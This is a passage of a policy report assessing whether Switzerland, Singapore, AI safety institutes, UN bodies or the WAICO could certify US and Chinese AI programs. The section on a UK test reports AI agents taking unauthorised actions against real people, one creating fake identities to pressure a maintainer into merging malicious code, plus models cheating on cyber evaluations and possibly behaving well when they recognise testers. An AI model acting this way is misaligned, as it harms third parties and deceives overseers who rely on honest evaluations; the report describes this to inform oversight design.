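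US officials worry that restricted chips reach China through Singapore. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the sale of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, in a case involving about $390 million. Nvidia's accounts made the problem look larger than it was, because customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, but the company shipped less than 2% there. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian has warned that the country could come to be seen as a grey zone for technology transfers, according to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry*. The prosecutions might help counter that impression, since they show that Singapore will investigate chip sales at home.

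### Where Washington placed the two countries

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is a rough guide to how far Washington trusted each country. The rule let 18 close allies and partners import advanced chips with few limits. Most others, including Switzerland and Singapore, each faced a default cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, half as many chips as the site in the example task. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

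The rule concerned the risk that chips would end up in China, so it doesn't show whether Washington would accept a Swiss inspector, since a country that guards chips badly could still count them honestly. But an inspector of American laboratories would see things far more sensitive than chips, and it would be strange for Washington to give that access to a state whose chip purchases it limited. The ranking might slightly reassure Beijing, because it didn't place either country among America's closest allies.

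### Pressure from either power

Hosting US-China trade talks in Geneva in May 2025 gave Switzerland little protection from US tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was there partly to discuss a separate trade agreement with the Swiss, who hoped to conclude it within weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025). In August, the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, one of its highest rates for any country. It agreed in November to reduce the rate to 15%, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. This dispute was about trade, but the United States could put similar pressure on Switzerland over an inspection report.

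Washington can also discourage Swiss companies without penalising Switzerland. In 2020, Switzerland opened a payment channel for selling food and medicine to Iran, with American approval for each contract. Swissinfo reports that the channel handled only six deals. Many banks refused to do business with Iran even when it was permitted, because they feared American fines. A Swiss auditing company with American clients might be just as reluctant to sign an adverse finding about an American laboratory.

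China has punished small countries too. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze political relations with Norway for six years, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winner. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from a military exercise in Taiwan. Singapore got them back about two months later.

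An adverse finding would anger only one side, so pressure from the two would not cancel out. A small state could most easily avoid this pressure by reporting that the evidence was inconclusive. A mandate could make that harder by requiring a number. In the example task, the certifier would state what share of the site's chip-hours it had accounted for, and the agreement would already have set 68% as the minimum. Swiss or Singaporean officials would then have less to decide and less to explain to an angry government. The figure also would not reveal how many chips the site held.

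### Switzerland and Singapore on the example task

Keeping four inspectors at a site day and night would take about 20 people, allowing for shifts and leave. Another ten could analyse records and run tests, so a certifier would need about 60 people in total to cover one site in each country.

Switzerland could probably find 60 people with the right experience. The national research program behind Apertus involves about 800 researchers, so 60 would be about 8% of them, though many are foreigners whose nationality might worry the US or China. Singapore would have more difficulty, but it can hire abroad quickly because it approves some work visas within days. Ten sites each in the US and China would need 600 people, which is too many for either Switzerland or Singapore to supply alone.

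| Test | Switzerland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Engineers have trained a large model; could staff one or two sites | Experience in testing models; would need to recruit for chip records |
| Perceived neutrality | Neutral by law, but sanctioned Russia and has the Crypto AG affair behind it | Both powers' companies work there, but so do American forces |
| Security against espionage | Swiss intelligence hid a CIA operation from its own government | A target for advanced hackers |
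| Legal authority | None abroad without a treaty or the host's consent | None abroad without a treaty or the host's consent |

A certifier in either country would attract spies. In 2018, the Dutch government said it had expelled Russian military intelligence officers who had planned to travel on to Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. In July 2025, Singapore's government said that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant links the group to China, so American officials would want to know whether Singapore could keep it out of a certifier's files.

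Swiss or Singaporean inspectors would need an agreement with both powers to enter American and Chinese data centres, because neutrality gives them no right of entry. In Switzerland, opponents of an important treaty can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, so a campaign about neutrality or American pressure could delay the work. Singapore's ruling party has a large majority in parliament, so it could act faster.

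Switzerland is the stronger candidate for the example task because it has the engineers and already has a model in its agreement with Georgia and Russia. American and Chinese specialists must first agree on how to check a chip log, and Singapore would be a better place for them to do that. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore should sign a finding alone if it can avoid it.

### Austria, Norway, the Emirates and India

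Austria has been permanently neutral since 1955 and already hosts the IAEA. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025) records an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts on those subjects in Vienna in December 2025. But Austria belongs to the European Union and applies its sanctions, so Beijing would have little reason to prefer it to Switzerland. Spies also favour Vienna, partly because Austria has traditionally punished espionage only when it harms Austria.

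Norway has the most relevant technical experience of the four. From 2007, it worked with Britain on ways for a country without nuclear weapons to check that another country had dismantled a warhead, and the two built an information barrier. The 2025 chip rule also favoured Norway, along with 17 other countries. However, China would see Norway as a poor choice of neutral party because it belongs to NATO.

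The United Arab Emirates has money, many chips and good relations with both powers, and it will host the global AI summit in 2028. But it develops its own models, and it relies on American permission to import chips, so it would be certifying the programs of its supplier and that supplier's main rival. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

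India could field far more engineers than the others, and it chaired the commission for prisoners of war in Korea. But China would almost certainly object to Indian inspectors. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their disputed border in 2020, and India takes part in the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

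## Could the network of AI safety institutes do it?

The AI safety institutes could certify some claims about finished models, because the best of them already test frontier AI for dangerous abilities. But they have almost no experience checking how a developer uses its chips, which the example task requires. Their international network could not certify anything in its own name. China is not a member, and the two most capable members are parts of the American and British governments.

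### Ten members and no treaty

The United States and the United Kingdom created the first AI safety institutes in late 2023. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its mission statement (2024). They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

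Both founding governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI), in the science ministry. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name describes the members' joint work more accurately, since they mostly compare ways of testing models. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the founding.

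The network has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract, employ inspectors or own equipment. Any certificate issued in the network's name would come from one or more members, each of which answers to its own government.

### China's counterpart

The network started without China. Chinese institutions then launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid for inclusion.

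CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, laboratories and government research centres. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China abroad. It also advises the government, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

The association does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make dangerous chemicals, and for content that the government considers harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. A certifier could probably find capable Chinese testers among these members, but would have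 to deal with each institution separately.

### Nobody clearly in charge

Neither government has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. It describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the officials who know how to test models are usually not the ones with the power to act on the results.

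In Washington, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it can't license a model or stop its release, and companies cooperate voluntarily. The National Security Agency has much more influence but mainly does intelligence and cyber operations. Nuclear officials have their own testing program, which has examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. In Beijing, the internet regulator requires security assessments from developers of large models, while other ministries handle industry, planning, science and policing.

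CAISI's recent history also shows that it has little independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations. CAISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model the next month, so the pause was either short or partial. Still, a certifier that takes such orders could not promise Beijing quarterly reports.

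### The UK institute at work

The UK institute has the best public record of any member. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, according to AISI, and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). American developers voluntarily let it test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off.

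The UK institute's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with a security company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that testers tried it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and the model broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into.

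Twelve successes out of 12 are good evidence of an ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of a perfect score. A certifier would often need to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is harder. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on an easier simulated network. The model completed the attack once in ten attempts (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). A model with a 10% success rate would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and testers might wrongly conclude that it could not do the task.

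More attempts would help but would not solve every problem. AISI has found that models can do more when testers give them more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A certificate would therefore have to state how much computing power the testers allowed and how they looked for cheating. The tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last "a lot longer", but two models beat it the first time it was used on them.

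### Testing together

The network's joint exercises show how much evaluators have to agree on before their results match.

| Exercise | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
| First half of 2025 | Two models with public weights, in ten languages including Mandarin | Safeguards vary between languages, and automated graders sometimes disagree with people |
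| July 2025 | AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testing agents raises new problems of method, which were the exercise's main subject |

These lessons are useful for a US-Chinese certifier because the two governments would have to agree on the languages, settings and graders as well as the questions. Otherwise, either could blame an unwelcome score on the method. But the network's members were friendly governments that wanted to improve their tests, and none was trying to catch another cheating.

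### When a test reached real people

In late July 2026, AI agents in a test run by the UK's AISI took actions against real people and organisations. The institute had set seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

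In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The testers had given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of their test environment to carry out the attacks. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Given these conditions, the software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising". The institute had no system to monitor the evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and staff discovered them on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the discovery.

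The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. This is a serious mistake for a body that might one day test a rival's models. If an American model had attacked a Chinese company from a certifier's computers, Beijing might have suspected that the attack was deliberate.

The institute handled the aftermath better. It publicly disclosed the failure, told the people affected and planned an outside review. It also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A certifier would need the same openness, but it should have live monitoring and tight network controls before it tests its first model.

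In April, the institute had already seen an agent in a closed environment work out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of the institute's research. A dishonest developer could exploit this ability by submitting a model trained to recognise the certifier and behave well during its tests.

### American reports on Chinese models

CAISI regularly tests Chinese models. Most of those it has tested have public weights, so it can download and run them without asking Beijing.

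| Date of report | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | Well behind leading American models in cyberattacks; safeguards did not stop it from attempting them |

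A Chinese official could hardly regard the September 2025 report as a neutral judgement, even if every measurement was correct. President Trump had told CAISI, in his AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary AI" (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The report still contained results that any government might want to know. Under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

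The May 2026 report is more careful. CAISI treated models like students and test tasks like exam questions. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and chose the values that best fitted the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds (3^2.3) of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

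CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. However, how far the model trails the frontier depends on the choice of tests. It scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, almost as well as GPT-5.5, but only 32% on a cyber test where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. DeepSeek's own selection of tests put the model about two months behind the frontier, rather than the eight months CAISI found.

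The UK institute's separate measurements support part of the American finding. AISI tested only cyber tasks, a narrower set of skills than the American institute measured, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind leading closed models. Both institutes found a larger gap than DeepSeek's figures suggested.

Cai Cuihong's refusal to accept assessment frameworks set by Washington applies to reports like these. Asia Society adds that Chinese researchers think a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, a view that officials in Washington can easily read as a demand for American technology. The current arrangement favours the United States because CAISI can study every part of a Chinese model with public weights, while Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret.

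### Could a third member sign the certificate?

CAISI is part of the US government, so it would not be a neutral intermediary. If it told Beijing that OpenAI had kept an agreement, the US government would be vouching for an American company, and if it examined DeepSeek, one party would be inspecting the other's company. CAISI could still be useful in an arrangement where each country tests the other's models.

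CnAISDA would have the same problem in Washington. One of its members, a research centre under China's industry ministry, also does work for the military industry. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist.

The UK institute is the best alternative on technical grounds, but Beijing would probably not see it as independent of Washington. It evaluated Kimi K3 with its US counterpart, CAISI, and the British cyber security agency that reviewed Zero Energy's design is part of GCHQ, a close partner of American intelligence. In September 2026 the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Such a role is normal for a national institute, which exists to advise its own government.

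Six of the other nine members are formal military allies of the United States. Singapore is not, and it has helped to lead the network's joint exercises, so it is the most plausible member to sign a certificate, despite its security ties with Washington. It could start with one American and one Chinese model whose developers volunteered. Both governments would approve the test plan, and Singaporean staff would run the tests inside each developer's data centre so that the model weights would not have to leave. But if Singapore borrowed experts from the British or American institutes, Beijing might see Singapore as a front for them. Singapore could more safely borrow equal numbers of experts from CAISI and from CnAISDA's members, and write the finding itself.

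### A model is only part of a program

A model test shows what one finished model did under particular conditions. It can't show how many chips the developer used, whether the public received the same version, or whether a more powerful model exists elsewhere. The institutes' experience therefore covers only some of the claims a certifier might have to check.

| Claim | The institutes' experience |
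|---|---|
| A site holds a certain number of chips | No published inspections |
| A training run stayed under an agreed size | No published checks of chip-hours |
| A developer tested a model before deploying it | Have run such tests themselves, with developers' consent |
| A model's safeguards work | Regularly try to break them |
| No secret program exists | No published searches |

A certifier couldn't fill the gap by estimating the size of a training run from the model's ability. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 2.1 in eight months. A model that matched an eight-month-old rival trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore have needed only 4.8 × 10²⁵, well under the limit in the example task. A surprisingly capable model could still justify asking for the developer's job records.

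The UK institute has begun to test more than finished models. By July 2026 its staff were attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor AI agents inside their own organisations, in order to find weaknesses in them. This work brings evaluators closer to a developer's daily operations, but it isn't meant to account for every large computing job.

For the example task, the institutes would have to learn to audit chip-hours. They could practise at a volunteer's data centre, where one team would hide a large training job among ordinary work and another would try to find it from the logs and power readings. Staffing would also be a problem, because covering one site in each country would take about 60 people. If the UK institute did the work alone, that would be more than half its technical staff.

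## Could the United Nations or another intergovernmental body do it?

No United Nations body could certify American or Chinese AI programs today, because none has the right to enter a data centre in either country without that country's consent. The UN could still help create a certifier, write its rules or choose its director. The newest alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. It has no power to inspect anyone, and the US government is unlikely to accept it as neutral.

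### What each UN body can order

| UN body | What it can do | Why it can't enter a laboratory by itself |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Make recommendations and create panels | Countries may ignore its recommendations |
| Security Council | Order inspections that bind every member | The United States and China each have a veto |
| Secretary-General | Mediate, appoint experts and investigate some matters | Investigators need the host's permission |
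| Specialised agencies | Do the work that their founding treaties describe | No agency's treaty covers inspecting AI |

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can impose inspections, as it did on Iraq in 1991. But the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any such resolution, so the Council can't send inspectors into either country's laboratories against that country's wishes.

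Once both powers had agreed to a certifier, their Security Council vetoes could help protect it. If the Council passed a binding resolution that created an inspectorate with no end date, ending the inspections would take a second resolution. Either power could veto that resolution, so neither could lawfully cancel the inspections alone. A government could still refuse to admit inspectors, but that would breach its obligations under the UN Charter.

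A dispute over Iran shows the limits of rules designed to get around a veto in the UN Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

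The Secretary-General can investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. In 2013, a UN team confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used near Damascus, but it could investigate only after Syria let it in, and its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. No similar arrangement exists for AI.

Specialised agencies can examine powerful countries that agree to it. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization has audited how governments, including those of the United States and China, oversee air safety. Its auditors look at the regulator's laws, training and records, which contain few military secrets. An AI agency could audit how each government checks its own developers. This would reassure a rival that feared careless companies, but not one that suspected the government itself of running a secret project.

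### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference for governments, companies and researchers. The resolution creating them, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote, so the United States let both go ahead.

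The United States had hardened its position by 12 February 2026, when it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with Paraguay casting the other no vote and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate, who called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate also said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

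China supported the panel, and its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. Governments would probably argue much harder over inspectors than over these experts, who would only summarise research.

The panel has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, helped pay for the panel's work. All three governments are American allies, so Beijing might object if the same donors paid for a certifier.

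The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The panel (2026) estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and that China has 15%. It found that most UN members depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, and it described the institutions that could independently assess AI's abilities and risks as "embryonic". The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

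The panel's work is very different from inspecting a country because it reviews existing research, while an inspector needs facts that a developer has not published. In the example task, the panel might estimate how much computation a known model required, but it could not find out what the site's chips had done last quarter. It also publishes one main report a year, and the example task requires four. An inspector's errors could also do more harm, since a false accusation of cheating could start a crisis, while the panel can correct a mistaken summary in its next report.

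UN scientists could do more to prepare for AI inspections. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. The group began its first worldwide trial in 1984, 12 years before governments signed the test ban treaty. A similar group for AI could test ways of checking chip records. The General Assembly would have to create this group or widen the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is only supposed to review existing research.

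The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good.

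Inspections are not a priority for most governments at the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. A certifier would therefore have to compete for attention and money with training programs and access to chips. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

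The UN's mandates also separate civilian AI from military AI. The General Assembly limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. Its separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, leaves out civilian AI. Because the same chips can do both kinds of work, a certifier with a mandate for only one would lose access whenever the host reclassified the work as the other.

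### What the UN's scientific advisers think is possible

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose 2025 brief on verification does not represent the UN's official position, considers some checks possible now or soon. These include how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and inference, where the chips are, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. The board lists four sources of evidence:

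- audits by people
- software records that are hard to falsify
- devices in or near the chips
- employees who can safely report wrongdoing

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the chips would check that the developer had done so before granting access. This could work well for a start-up that rents its chips, but it would not be enough for the example task, because a government that wanted to hide a training run could order the chip owner to keep quiet.

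For relations between rivals, the board also suggests adding tamper-detecting meters to existing data centres to record how much energy the chips use and how they communicate. The meters would not reveal the computation itself, but they could help identify a large training run, because 32,000 chips working on one run would have to exchange data constantly, which ordinary jobs on small groups of chips do not require. For sensitive checks, the board lists a jointly built and guarded data centre, similar to the one Harack and colleagues plan.

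Experts disagree widely about the most ambitious option, chips that can prove what they have computed. According to the board, optimists think such chips could be mass-produced within two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think they are impossible. The board expects any system to begin with simpler methods, such as developers' own reports and software records. It warns that developers could avoid some checks by renting chips in another country.

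All this would be useful to a certifier, but the board doesn't propose that the UN become one. It describes what a certifier could measure and leaves the political decisions to governments.

### The ITU and the disarmament institute

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva, sets technical standards for communications. It already works on AI benchmarks, and the United States and China both take part. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and her predecessor was Chinese. The ITU could help the two countries agree on a standard format for chip records, so that a "chip-hour" meant the same thing in both.

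However, the ITU has no power to enter a data centre, and its close relations with AI companies would make it an awkward certifier. In July 2026, it helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as presidents and heads of UN agencies. That membership is reasonable for a commission whose first priority is bringing the internet to people who lack it, but a certifier would need more distance from the companies it might have to accuse.

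The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, also in Geneva, studies arms control and military technology. It could bring American and Chinese specialists together for unofficial work on inspection methods, including those for military sites. But it is small, depends heavily on voluntary contributions, and has no inspectors.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A month later it had 38 members, according to TNW's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. None belongs to the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States.

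Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and does not include inspection among its tasks. Those tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, coordinating technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks.

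A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council can meet when two thirds of the members are present. It must try to reach consensus, and if that fails, decisions need two thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26 countries, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision. China has no veto under this rule, so the other members could in theory outvote it.

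The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start work with very few members and lose its international character. Members can leave with a year's notice. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A certifier should have much stricter funding rules, so that an AI developer can't help pay for its own inspection.

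The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so WAICO could one day have a technical office that audits data centres in member countries. The members would have to agree to the audits, and the office would have no rights in the United States. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have limited technical capacity, so Chinese engineers might have to do much of the work, in which case the rest of the world would see the audits as China inspecting itself.

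### Open to all, but based in Shanghai

Beijing presents WAICO as an organisation for the whole world. Any country can apply, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all parties to join before the signing (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). President Xi Jinping called its creation a response to the appeals of developing countries in the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of a plan Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*).

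WAICO's openness suits China's interests. China does not belong to the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes, so it gains from a forum that developing countries can join and where it is the strongest member. Openness also lets Beijing contrast WAICO with American-led groups that choose their members. The offer may still be sincere, since poorer countries have good reasons to want training and cheap models. But WAICO could still depend heavily on China, which has by far the largest economy among the members, hosts the headquarters and has led the project from the start.

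Some Western specialists doubt that WAICO will do much. Speakers at a private meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, thinks development and access to AI are also central to WAICO, so people may be wrong to see it mainly as a rule-writing body. If she is right, WAICO has even less to do with certification.

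US government statements suggest that it would refuse certification by such a body. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was open to working with other countries on specific dangers such as cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan had already complained that Chinese companies were influencing international efforts to govern AI.

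After WAICO's launch, the State Department drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to TNW, it named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it when the news came out. Such a letter might be aimed at dual memberships like that of Kazakhstan, which belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on chip supply chains.

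Even a friendlier US administration would have trouble accepting WAICO as a neutral intermediary. Its staff would work in Shanghai, where Chinese security services could watch them and their computers. American officials would almost certainly refuse to give such an organisation the job logs of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The UN and WAICO on the four tests

| Test | UN bodies | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
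| Technical competence | Strong scientific advisers, but no inspectors who check chip records | No inspectors and no record of technical audits |
| Perceived neutrality | China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance; the US voted against the panel's members | China founded and hosts it; no G7 country belongs |
| Security against espionage | Past spying and hacking | New, but exposed to Chinese intelligence |
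| Legal authority | A binding Security Council resolution could provide it, if both powers agreed | None in the US, and none to inspect its own members |

The UN's record on espionage would worry both powers. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and China would have reason to fear the same from inspections of its AI programs. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not publicly disclose the breach until journalists reported it the following year.

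A certifier that depended on the UN's regular budget could also lose money over a dispute unrelated to AI. President Trump has told officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others.

### Is universal membership worth the trouble?

Supporters of universal membership argue that it would make a certifier more legitimate, because governments would find it harder to dismiss a body they had helped create. China, which has called for developing countries to have more say, would also find it awkward to reject such a body.

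Wide membership also has a practical advantage. If only the United States and China accepted inspections, either could rent chips in a third country and train a forbidden model there. A treaty that covered every country with large data centres would make this harder. It would not need all 193 UN members, because most have few advanced chips.

The first drawback is delay. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel, the General Assembly settled its terms 11 months later, and the first report appeared in July 2026. That is fairly quick for the UN, but it still took almost two years to get a first report from a panel with no power over anyone. Decisions on findings could be even slower. The forbidden run in the example task takes 29 days, and a council of dozens of countries might take longer than that to reach consensus on whether it had happened.

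Political appointments are harder to avoid. UN bodies try to represent every region, which is fair for a panel that advises the whole world. But a certifier that had to spread its posts evenly across regions would end up with weaker inspectors, because few countries have engineers who have run a very large training job. Governments would also push their own candidates, and the objections to the panel's members suggest that some would treat nationality as proof of bias.

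The evidence would be harder to keep secret if member governments could see it. If three people from each of the 193 delegations had access, 579 people could read the files, on top of the roughly 60 staff needed to cover one site in the United States and one in China. Any of them might work for an intelligence service.

The certifier could avoid much of this by keeping its members out of individual cases. They would approve the rules and budget but would not see job records or vote on findings. They would still have to choose the director, and the United States would be unlikely to accept one elected against its wishes by a large majority, as happened with the panel. Both powers would probably demand the right to reject candidates. A veto would give other countries less control, but the certifier could not do its job without the trust of the two governments it was inspecting.

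## Could private auditing firms do it?

Private auditing firms could probably start work sooner than any other candidate, because they need only a contract with the developer to get access. But no firm has yet audited an AI developer thoroughly enough to catch a government that wanted to cheat, and a firm can't enter a laboratory that refuses access.

### Evaluators, accountants and inspectors

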